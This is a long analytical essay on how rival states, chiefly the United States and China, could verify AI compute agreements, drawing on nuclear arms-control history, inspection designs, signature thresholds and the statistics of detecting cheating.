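
The four Western sponsors say that the agency has lost track of material close to weapons grade and that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, replies that Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot carry them out under attack. He cites two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on obligations that unforeseen events make impossible. He says the agency withdrew its own inspectors for the same reason and has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. He calls the Board's resolution a political tool of the United States,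 which was bombing the sites it wanted inspected. In November he said that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

Najafi has a strong case that nobody can safely inspect a site during air strikes, but his case against the 2025 finding is weaker. The Board was judging Iran's conduct since 2019, before any of the strikes, and the safeguards agreement lets the Board act without proof of diversion if the agency cannot verify that there has been none.

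The war also does not fully explain why Iran has not said where its enriched uranium is. The Board asked Iran in June 2026 to declare what remained, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. A written answer would not endanger inspectors, but it might tell the United States and Israel where to bomb. Iran has reason to doubt that the agency could keep the answer secret, since the Associated Press read the agency's confidential November report on the day members received it. Iran also complained that month about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

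Better seals and cameras would not have settled any of this. A compute inspectorate that held a list of where a state keeps its best chips would have the same problem, since a rival planning an attack would want that list.

### Proposals for an AI agency

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. This body would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. In September 2024 an expert panel appointed by Guterres did not recommend creating an agency yet, but thought states might later need an institution to verify and enforce rules if the dangers grew.

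A permanent agency would gain experience that a temporary team would lack, and it would give states with few AI chips some say in rules that affect them. A finding against China would also carry more weight coming from the agency's multinational staff than from the Pentagon.

The most serious objection is that the IAEA has never done this job. It mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons, which accepted inspection partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. In the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, the IAEA draws conclusions only about material in "selected facilities" that those states have volunteered. The first AI agreement would probably require the United States and China to open their most valuable facilities, without letting them volunteer only harmless ones.

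In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work everywhere, including in the great powers, under one international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would keep its bombs until the system was running, and partly because Moscow expected to be outvoted in any UN body. China could also object today that it would be outvoted, given how the Board voted on Iran. If the United States and China could each veto findings, the agency could never find either of them in violation. Without vetoes, the state with fewer allies on the board would have little reason to join. Even if the agency did find a violation, either state could use its Security Council veto to block enforcement.

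Neutral equipment would be hard to find as well. The most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and the machines inside them come largely from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Singapore makes older chips, but mostly in foreign-owned factories. A neutral state could host the agency's headquarters and still be unable to make the processors for its network taps.

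Examining chips requires less than making them, and researchers in Bochum searched chips for planted changes without needing a factory. An agency could pay for similar laboratories in countries such as India, Brazil and Switzerland and test their work with doctored chips. This would take years, but the two powers could then send a disputed chip somewhere other than each other's laboratories.

Staffing would also be on a different scale from the IAEA's. IAEA inspectors spent about 13,000 days in the field worldwide in 2014. A guard of ten people on each of three daily shifts would use 10,950 working days a year at one data centre. Cankaya's proposed design, with continuous watch over the building and audit room, could need as much staff time at a couple of sites as the IAEA spends everywhere. The money should be easier to find than the staff, because the IAEA's regular safeguards budget for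 2014 was about 2% of the price of a $9 billion data centre. But if the two powers paid most of the bill, either could cripple the inspection agency by withholding its share. They could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance.

Critics also say that an agency would come too late. The IAEA began work in 1957, but members did not agree on a general right to look for undeclared activities until 1997. An AI agency could start faster by using the IAEA's methods of sealing, testing and coded sampling, but it would lack the IAEA's forty years of precedent about what inspectors may demand.

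Some of these objections weaken if the agency has a narrower job than the IAEA. It could keep the seals, run the laboratories and publish measurements, while governments interpret the results, as they do with data from the test-ban treaty's staff in Vienna. The agency's staff would then not have to vote on whether a great power had cheated. But the United States and China would still supply most of the chips, money and specialists, so they might prefer to inspect each other directly and use people from third countries only as witnesses.

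## Inspection run jointly by rivals

The United States and China could inspect each other directly in two ways. In reciprocal inspection, each sends its own people and instruments to the other's sites and draws its own conclusions. In joint operation, they run parts of the inspection together, and neither can complete those parts without the other. Third-party inspection, the IAEA's model, gives the work to an outside body. A system can combine all three. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, propose an agreement led by the United States and China in which an international agency would work alongside separate American and Chinese verification efforts.

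Rivals would therefore have to settle, decision by decision, what to share:

| Decision | How rivals could share it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Both approve every choice | One side spots a flaw and keeps quiet |
| Manufacture | Both keep observers in the factory | Someone swaps parts after they leave it |
| Installation | A mixed team fits and seals the devices | The host has a cable the team never sees |
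| Keys | Each holds one, and devices need several signatures | A party refuses to sign |
| Updates | Both read the new code before signing it | A party lets the old version lapse |
| Staffing | Equal numbers work in mixed pairs | A government calls its people home |
| Analysis | Each runs the same program on its own computers | The results differ and nobody can break the tie |
| Verdict | Both must agree | The host blocks any finding against itself |

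The verdict is the only decision rivals should not make jointly, because either could veto a finding against itself. They can share the evidence and the method of analysis and then judge separately, as members of the nuclear test-ban treaty do.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to judge the other's tests mainly from their seismic waves. Analysts average the strength of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude, M, and then work back to the explosion's yield in kilotons, q, using

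M = A + B log q + bias correction

where A and B come from past tests of known yield. The correction allows for the rock beneath the test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet sites carries them well, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger than an equal American one. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, illustrate the problem with an American test in Alaska in 1965. Its announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the formula fitted to Nevada gave 300. An error of that size would make a legal 50-kiloton test look like one of nearly 190.

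As a remedy, the treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, which would help both work out the correction. But this exchange was due only on ratification, which some American senators opposed because they doubted the yield measurements. Their opposition delayed the data that would have reduced their doubts, and the exchange did not happen until June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

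Private scientists acted sooner. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, to which the US government was not a party. By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, around 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and they later added two more stations. The agreement also provided for stations near the American test site in Nevada.

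The Soviet Union had suspended testing in August 1985, so at first the stations had no tests to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test, and the stations never recorded one. But their recordings of earthquakes, and of chemical explosions that the partners set off that September, showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The project also established that the Soviet authorities would accept American instruments in a region normally closed to foreigners.

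Van der Vink and Paine think that a lack of better data was never the main obstacle. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but all were within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union was complying. They accuse American officials who wanted to keep testing of exaggerating the uncertainty. Paine worked for the NRDC, which campaigned for a test ban, so this is partly one side's account. Still, the figures support the narrower point that the evidence did not show cheating.

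### Measuring each other's bombs

The two governments ran their own trial in 1988, the Joint Verification Experiment. It tested a method Washington preferred, which requires access to the test site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens shows the yield. Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American specialists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

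The experiment was a poor test of whether cheating would be caught, since both sides wanted it to succeed, but it led to detailed rules. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a protocol that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. The inspecting party had to bring two identical sets of equipment so that the host could keep one to examine. The host could also fit devices to the cables to block signals that might reveal the weapon's design. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it entered into force in December. By then the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so the Americans never used their new rights at a Soviet test.

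### At the gates of two missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from June 1988, banned a class of land-based missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them within three years. US officials worried about Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25's first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so the Soviets might have shipped new SS-20s from the plant disguised as SS-25s.

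From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant and watched its exits around the clock, an arrangement called portal monitoring. They could measure and weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and could have eight SS-25 canisters opened each year, but had no right to enter the factory. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles.

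The worst dispute was over CargoScan, an X-ray scanner the Americans had installed that could show which type of missile was in a closed canister. In March 1990 the Soviets moved several missiles out without letting the Americans scan them, while the two sides were still arguing over how to operate the machine. They resolved the dispute through diplomacy, and monitoring continued until the treaty's inspection rights expired in May 2001.

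Portal monitoring was reciprocal, because each side staffed its own post and drew its own conclusions, but both sides had to agree on the equipment. It worked at Votkinsk but provided no information about missiles made elsewhere. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from a different manufacturer and left the INF Treaty in August 2019.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that would apply the same idea to cables leaving a data centre, although files are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

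### Neighbours who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil went further and created a shared inspectorate. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards, and each had reason to suspect the other of wanting a bomb. Their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive plants in 1987. In July 1991 the two countries promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and agreed to set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

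Two commissioners from Argentina and two from Brazil govern ABACC, and the post of secretary alternates between the two nationalities. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Most work for nuclear bodies at home and join ABACC for particular inspections. They audit records of nuclear material, take measurements and use seals and cameras. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it.

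The inspectors have good reason to look hard, because their own country would suffer most if the neighbour cheated. Other governments have less reason to feel safe, since the two countries could agree to overlook each other's violations. A further agreement signed in December 1991 reduces that worry by letting the IAEA inspect the same plants and draw its own conclusions.

ABACC has operated for more than thirty years without reporting that Argentina or Brazil diverted material to weapons. But the two governments had become friendlier before they created it, and neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect. Its record is better evidence that a joint inspectorate can preserve trust than that it can create trust between hostile powers.

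An American-Chinese secretariat following this pattern could store sealed equipment, draw random samples and schedule visits. It could have equal numbers of staff from each side and leave rulings on violations to the two governments.

Other countries would still want to know whether to believe the results. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence agencies could rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States, because each would gain by exposing the other. This assumes that the two never decide to ignore each other's violations, which is the reason to include observers from other countries.

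### A room inside a room

A trusted cluster is a small set of computers, secured by both parties, on which they check sensitive claims. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting party supplies, guards and operates the computers in an inner room, because it has to trust their results. The host controls an outer room to keep its secrets from leaving. It can line the walls with metal to block radio signals, search the operators on their way out and watch what appears on their screens.

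If the inspecting party runs 100 safety tests on the host's model and each returns only pass or fail, the answers can carry at most 100 bits out of the building. A host that knows the tests can run them in advance and check the answers against its own results before releasing them, as in Cankaya's audit room.

That protection weakens if the inspecting party keeps its tests secret so that the host cannot practise for them. According to Harack, another reason for secrecy is that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. The parties could compromise by using some open tests, whose results the host can predict, and a few secret ones with a strict limit on answer length.

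The inspecting party also has to choose chips for rerunning the host's work. It may want the same chips the host uses, even though it suspects them of containing a backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest having the host convert its code to run on the inspecting party's preferred hardware, then comparing the results. The conversion takes work, but a backdoor would then have to produce results close to the correct ones to escape notice.

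Both sides would care where the cluster is. If it is in the host's country, the host can cut the power or seize the computers in a crisis. If it is in the inspecting party's country, the host has to send its most valuable files to a rival. A neutral country avoids both problems, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the parties might have to build a new facility there and spend years confirming that no chip supplier had added a weakness. They also think several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips are insecure. The outer room is one such layer, because any message from a rigged chip would still have to get past the host.

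### Code that both sides have read

Rivals can avoid pooling their secrets if they agree on a program and each runs it on its own data. British and American health agencies already do this with cancer records. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes how approved scripts run at the same time inside the firewalls of England's disease registry and the US National Cancer Institute. Each script returns only totals for its site. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, then adds the totals so that neither agency sees the other's figures.

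The system also adds random noise to each combined count and hides any result below five, so that nobody can identify a patient. With the settings the agencies chose, the noise would typically shift a simple count by about one, which hardly affects a count of 4,000 patients. But somebody who could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers would cancel most of the noise, so the agencies also have to limit the number of questions.

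Compute inspectors could borrow the shared scripts and the enclave, but the noise and the hidden small counts would defeat the purpose of an inspection. Those features make it hard to tell whether any one patient is in the data, and an inspector may need to know whether a data centre ran a single forbidden job. An inspection program would therefore have to answer a very narrow question exactly.

OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried this approach on an AI model in a demonstration. As OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains, Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied a set of biology questions. An evaluation program ran inside the secure enclave of an Nvidia H100 chip and used PySyft, OpenMined's software for analysing data that its owner keeps private. In a real evaluation, this setup would hide the questions from the company and the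 model from the government.

The 2024 pilot was more modest than Harack's account of private data suggests. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the pilot used only public material, namely GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and questions from CAMEL-bio, a public dataset. OpenMined acknowledges that the pilot missed its central goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other, but reports that a later evaluation achieved this with a proprietary frontier model. NIST is now working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's data.

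American and Chinese inspectors could use the same procedure for reading and approving code, but they would have to run it somewhere harder to attack than Nvidia's enclave, such as a trusted cluster.

### Who holds the keys

A device can enforce joint decisions by refusing any instruction without enough valid signatures. Engineers store each party's public key in the device during assembly and set the number of signatures required. If k of the n parties must sign, any k can act together, and any n − k + 1 can block the rest.

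If the United States and China must both sign, either can block the other. If a third state joins and any two signatures suffice, no single party can block anything, but any two can overrule the third. The same threshold has very different effects on a software update, an alarm and a shutdown:

| Signatures required | Update | Alarm | Shutdown of one party's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one party | Each can rewrite the rules alone | Each can demand an investigation | Each can switch off a rival |
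| Both of two | Either can veto a change | The host can suppress it | The host can block it |
| Two of three | Two can impose rules on the third | The inspecting party needs an ally | Two can switch off the third |

An update can change everything else the device does, so a two-party system needs both parties to sign each one. For the same reason, Aarne and Petrie recommend that all the major powers sign. They note that the rules could then be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant party would accept. Smaller states could share one signature. Under weighted voting, a major power would probably insist on enough votes to block a change, which would be 34 out of 100 if a change needed 67.

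Requiring every party to sign works badly when updates expire, as the regular updates for the flexHEG chip would. Suppose a device stops unless it receives a new update every month, and each party has a 5% chance of failing to sign in time. If there are two parties and both must sign, the chance of a lapse is 1 − 0.95², or about 10% a month and 71% over a year. If any two of three can sign, the chance falls to about 0.7% a month and 8% over a year. Real refusals would be less random, since a political crisis could make two parties refuse at once.

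The parties could therefore make it easier to extend an old update than to approve a new one. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a state can publicly sign stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep some of its data centres on the old version. The devices there cannot detect that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest making devices report which version they are running, though a cheating state could claim to have lost some of its chips in transit. They also suggest keeping each party's signing key inside a device that will not sign two conflicting versions.

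If extensions need two of three signatures, two states can threaten to let the third's chips lapse along with their own. This threat would be most dangerous if one of the two had secretly found a way round the controls, because its chips would keep running.

Any party should be able to raise an alarm alone, since a cheating host would refuse to sign a joint one. To discourage false alarms, an alarm should lead only to an agreed next step, such as a joint visit, and each party should get a limited number a year. The INF Treaty similarly let each side make a limited number of short-notice inspections of declared missile sites, 20 a year at first and 10 in the later years, without giving a reason or asking the host's consent.

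No approval threshold works for remote shutdown between two parties. If the inspecting party can stop the host's chips on its own, it has a weapon to use in a crisis. If the host must consent, the switch is useless against a host that cheats. A third signatory would hold the deciding vote, and both rivals would put great pressure on it. The two powers would do better to leave remote shutdown out of their agreement and respond to violations in other ways, such as suspending their own compliance.

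Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement that would let the inspecting party see which chips had a licence but not withhold one. The host's chips would need regularly renewed licences, which the host's own licensing computers would issue. The inspecting party would watch all communication with those computers, so smuggled or unregistered chips would stop working unless the host licensed them where the inspecting party could see it.

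For chips that fall into other hands, Aarne and Petrie suggest a design in which each chip accepts a licence from any one of several major states and stops working only if all of them refuse. This could disable a criminal group's chips without giving any one government a global off switch, but it would not restrain a major state that could license its own chips.

### What joint research gives away

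Someone has to develop these devices and procedures before rivals can run them together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a shared goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", which amounts to coordination, and thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now.

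Parallel work is safer for secrets, but it may leave each side with a system that the other has no reason to trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which twelve Chinese and Western authors published through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses how to make the research itself mutually trusted. It considers how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that the other side can check, and sets out three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that these mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and discussions with governments and industry. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but it shows that Chinese and Western researchers can work on the subject together in public.

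Bucknall and colleagues judge verification to be one of the safer subjects for cooperation between rivals, because checking a claim reveals less than exploring a system. For example, confirming that a host trained a model on a declared dataset need not reveal anything the host has not already declared. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own.

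The risk depends on what the researchers build. Building a security feature for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of how the chips work, which the United States has tried hard to keep from China. Researchers who study how to inspect a data centre may learn what protects it. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a participant could plant a backdoor in the system that would later let its government fake compliance.

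Their remedy is to develop the system in public and pay outsiders to find its flaws. This would probably catch careless mistakes and clumsy backdoors. But an intelligence agency that found a subtle flaw would have good reason to keep it for later use, and a reward would not persuade it to report the flaw. Each side's own specialists therefore also need to attack the system, and they could demand changes to anything they could not explain.

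Partners can also choose joint projects that reveal less. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about Cankaya's design, argues that rivals will probably never accept a jointly trusted chip but can agree to physical inspection. Joint work on glass splitters, seals and searches of inspectors would reveal little about anybody's AI models. Measuring together how often honest AI chips fail would reveal somewhat more, but negotiators need those figures to set Cankaya's limit on faults. Researchers could start collecting them on ordinary commercial chips now. That would avoid the mistake of the 1974 treaty, whose calibration data had to wait for ratification.

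## How much doubt an agreement can bear

Negotiators need those failure rates because some doubt will remain after any inspection. The parties could keep checking the instruments that check other instruments forever, but they can stop once the doubt is too small for anyone to benefit from. Cryptographers have worked out when that happens.

### Cheating that isn't worth the risk

When parties who distrust each other compute something together from private data, the designer of the method has to decide what kind of cheat to guard against. Methods that assume everyone follows the rules are fast but protect little. Methods that withstand a cheat who will do anything have usually been too slow to use. In their 2007 paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell defined a cheat in between, the covert adversary, who will break any rule but does not want to get caught. They thought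 this described much of business, politics and diplomacy.

Their protocols guarantee that every attempt to cheat runs at least a fixed risk of detection, called the deterrence factor ε. In the simplest version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation. The other opens one at random to check it, and they use the remaining copy. Somebody who doctors one copy gets caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies and all but one opened, ε is 9/10. Arms controllers use the same random selection for devices, but copies of a calculation take almost no effort to make.

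If a host has a 10% chance of getting caught each time it cheats, it has a 90% chance of getting caught at least once in 22 attempts.

Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, applies the idea to data centres. Cheating does not pay if

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain. In this form the cheat keeps the gain even after detection. If detection takes the gain away, the condition becomes p × C > (1 − p) × G, which is easier to meet:

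| Gain compared with the cost of getting caught | Break-even chance of detection if the cheat keeps the gain | Break-even chance if the cheat loses it |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10% | 9% |
| Half | 50% | 33% |
| Equal | 100% | 50% |
| Ten times | None: cheating always pays | 91% |

Which column applies depends on how quickly inspectors detect a violation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that inspectors get no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after the host has trained and copied the model. To have a 90% chance of catching a sixty-day run by its halfway point, they would need about a 7.4% chance of noticing it each day.

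### A rehearsed attack, a timid accuser, a decisive prize

The chance of detection is hard to estimate because the host can build its own copies of the taps and practise on them in secret. It would then use only the attacks that had worked reliably. Cankaya acknowledges this in his draft but argues that the host still has to beat every layer at once, on every attempt. Suppose three independent layers would each catch an unpractised attack half the time. Together they would catch 87.5% of them. If practice cuts each layer's chance to 5%, the total falls to 14%.

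That might still be enough if the attack had to succeed anew each day for two months. But a flaw that works reliably on the first day will probably work on the sixtieth, so repeating the attack adds little risk for the host. The better protection is whatever the host cannot copy. The host cannot rehearse against the inspecting party's random choices or find out in advance which of its own engineers will talk.

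Getting caught carries a penalty only if someone imposes one. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that Washington would. NIPP (2026) argues that the United States is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If Beijing believed that, even the certainty of being caught would not deter it.

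An accuser also has to convince others. In Aumann and Lindell's basic version, the honest party knows that somebody cheated but cannot prove it to an outsider. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes an improved version in which the honest party can publish a certificate of the cheating without revealing its own data, and nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party. Compute inspection could achieve only part of this. The inspecting party could publish a signed hash and announce that the host had failed to produce matching data. The host could reply that it had produced the data and that a rigged computer had rejected it. Proving who was right might mean publishing the secret record itself.

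The gain is the most troubling term. Daley notes that a large enough lead in AI might be lasting and decisive. A state that believed one secret run could give it such a lead would be in the bottom row of the table. Similarly, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on it changes the balance of power less.

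Daley therefore considers a weaker agreement, in which states may carry out large training runs as long as they declare them beforehand and allow monitoring. A state gains less by hiding a run when its rivals are openly doing similar ones. Daley concedes that a state with a commanding lead would have little reason to accept even this.

Deterrence also protects the host less than the inspecting party. Aumann and Lindell accept that a party that risks cheating may learn the other side's private data, and catching an inspector who did this would not make the host's data secret again.

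### An alarm every ten days

Aumann and Lindell also require that a protocol never accuse an honest party. Inspectors of real machines cannot promise that. Suppose they audit 10,000 records a day, and one honest record in 100,000 fails to match when they rerun the work. A data centre that has never broken a rule will then trigger an alarm about every ten days, or 37 times a year.

Stray memory errors, such as those from cosmic rays, would cause few mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about thirty such errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, if each AI chip counts as one device, a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about four a month, and audits would rarely land on one. Software would probably cause more mismatches. An engineer might log the wrong version of a program, which could produce the same mismatch as a cheat hiding an unapproved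 model.

A host could not hide much computing in this noise. If one record in 100,000 were false and stood for a proportionate share of the work, the 200,000 chips could divert 1,440 chip-hours a month while at most doubling the number of alarms. At that rate, the hypothetical forbidden run of 2.88 million chip-hours would take more than 160 years. As before, this covers only work that leaves false records. The limit also does not help if a single forbidden use matters, such as one session spent planning a cyberattack.

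The noise does give the host an excuse. Suppose the inspecting party thought, before an alarm, that there was a 5% chance the host was cheating at this rate. One alarm should raise its estimate to just under 10%, which is too low to justify an accusation. The host can blame the mismatch on another software fault, and it will usually be telling the truth.

False alarms also give hawks in the inspecting country a grievance. A legislator could accurately announce that inspectors had found 37 mismatches in a year and that the government had punished none of them. But if the government punished every mismatch, an honest host would be penalized within days and would have no reason to stay honest. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal gets harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, though they add that a modest rate would not change their results much.

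Counting over longer periods helps. An honest host would average about nine alarms a quarter and would exceed fifteen in only about one quarter in forty. A host that doubled the rate would exceed fifteen nearly three times in four. Negotiators could therefore agree that up to fifteen alarms a quarter would lead only to routine checks. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion treaty set a precedent for such tolerance. Because nobody can predict the exact power of a nuclear explosion, they allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, a provision known as the "whoops" clause, according to van der Vink and Paine.

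### What to do with a mismatch

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. The inspecting party begins by asking the host to explain, preferably through a permanent commission of experts like those some arms control treaties have set up. If the explanation fails, it examines the relevant machines, staff or jobs more closely. If it audited 10,000 more records from the same machines and 0.1% of them were false, the chance of finding no false ones would be about 1 in 22,000, so a clean result would clear the host of falsifying records on that scale. These investigations take time and money, which gives the host a reason to keep careful logs.

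Next, the parties can relax the rules on secrecy. The tests could release more than a yes or no, and more people could read the host's records. The host's own employees would be the first to get access, and in the worst case the inspecting party would read the host's code. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output might reveal an algorithm. In an emergency, the inspecting party could demand that the host switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. If the equipment in a $9 billion data centre lasts four years, each idle day wastes about $6 million.

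Some cases will remain unresolved. For these, Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty, or a full one imposed with some probability, so that a host cannot build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones. An honest host would sometimes be penalized for a fault, so the penalty should be mild. Several months of extra audits would be easier to accept than a fine or a trade sanction.

Cankaya's draft sets a stricter goal, a procedure that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. It leaves the details open and raises the question of what AI inspectors could learn from weapons inspections. If enough alarms give inspectors access to the host's code, any such procedure also gives an inspecting government that wants the code a reason to trigger alarms. A fixed yearly limit on the most intrusive steps would reduce that temptation, but a cheating host would then know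 how many it had to wait out.

### Access that reassures and exposes

The severe responses are hard to accept because they reveal the most. Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that it deters it, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the deal. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even when both states would be better off with one.

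They find the pattern in several arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks were. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then decided it could not accept them itself. The INF Treaty became possible once the two sides settled for much narrower access.

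Iraq shows what happens when nobody finds a workable level of inspection. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept blocking inspectors from sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared an American-backed coup more than suspicion, and that Washington mistook the obstruction for proof of hidden weapons. Others have argued that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons. On either account, his refusal to admit inspectors was poor evidence of what they would have found.

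Like a battleship, a data centre is large, takes a long time to build and uses a lot of power. But Daley observes that the same chips inside it may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who check what the chips are doing therefore come close to all of these uses.

Daley's main claim is that AI makes the trade-off unstable, so progress on one side can make the other worse. Better analysis helps inspectors detect a forbidden run, but it also lets them infer more from harmless data. Reports of when chips are busy may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools. The host therefore releases less, which increases doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side then demand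 more access, which makes the host even more nervous.

Designers reply that inspectors need not see the data. A Lawfare article on a possible treaty between the United States and China argues that running agreed programs on private data would allow this, and Cankaya's design releases only hashes and verdicts. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

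These designs still involve the trade-off, but sometimes the host has to reveal very little. If the audit room released one verdict a day for all 10,000 audits, it would reveal at most one bit a day, but a failure would give no clue about where to look. Identifying the failed record would take about 13 more bits, and at one alarm every ten days, the host would reveal those only once in that time.

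Other leaks are harder to shrink. The number of hashes that Cankaya's taps send out shows how busy the data centre is, unless the gateway pads the traffic to a constant level. Guards learn the building's layout and routines. Daley accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but not what an intelligence agency can deduce by combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records. He says researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not across a whole system facing a hostile state.

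Daley is right that better monitoring could wreck an agreement, but he explains how this could happen without giving a case in which it did. The INF negotiators addressed this danger with a scanner that identified a banned missile while hiding the design of a permitted one. Hashes and verdicts could similarly let inspectors check models and code, the host's most valuable secrets, without revealing them. The host would still have to decide whether it could accept rivals knowing how busy its chips are.

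### Three inspections or seven

Instruments cannot determine how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to tolerate, and Daley stresses that neither was a technical finding.

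Science could not have settled how many inspections were enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose instruments recorded seventy unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose which to visit at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 4% chance of finding it and seven would have a 10% chance. If ten were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 37% and 68%. Someone who feared a single test would think both numbers hopeless, while someone who feared a series would think seven far better than three. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but that would not have settled which fear to plan for. The treaty the powers signed that year did not cover underground tests, so neither side got any inspections.

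Van der Vink and Paine describe how the United States used doubt about the size of Soviet underground tests in the 1980s to accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. Seismic estimates then had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered this good enough because repeated cheating would show up. In 1977 an Air Force panel conceded that the estimates needed correcting for the rock under the Soviet sites, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations.

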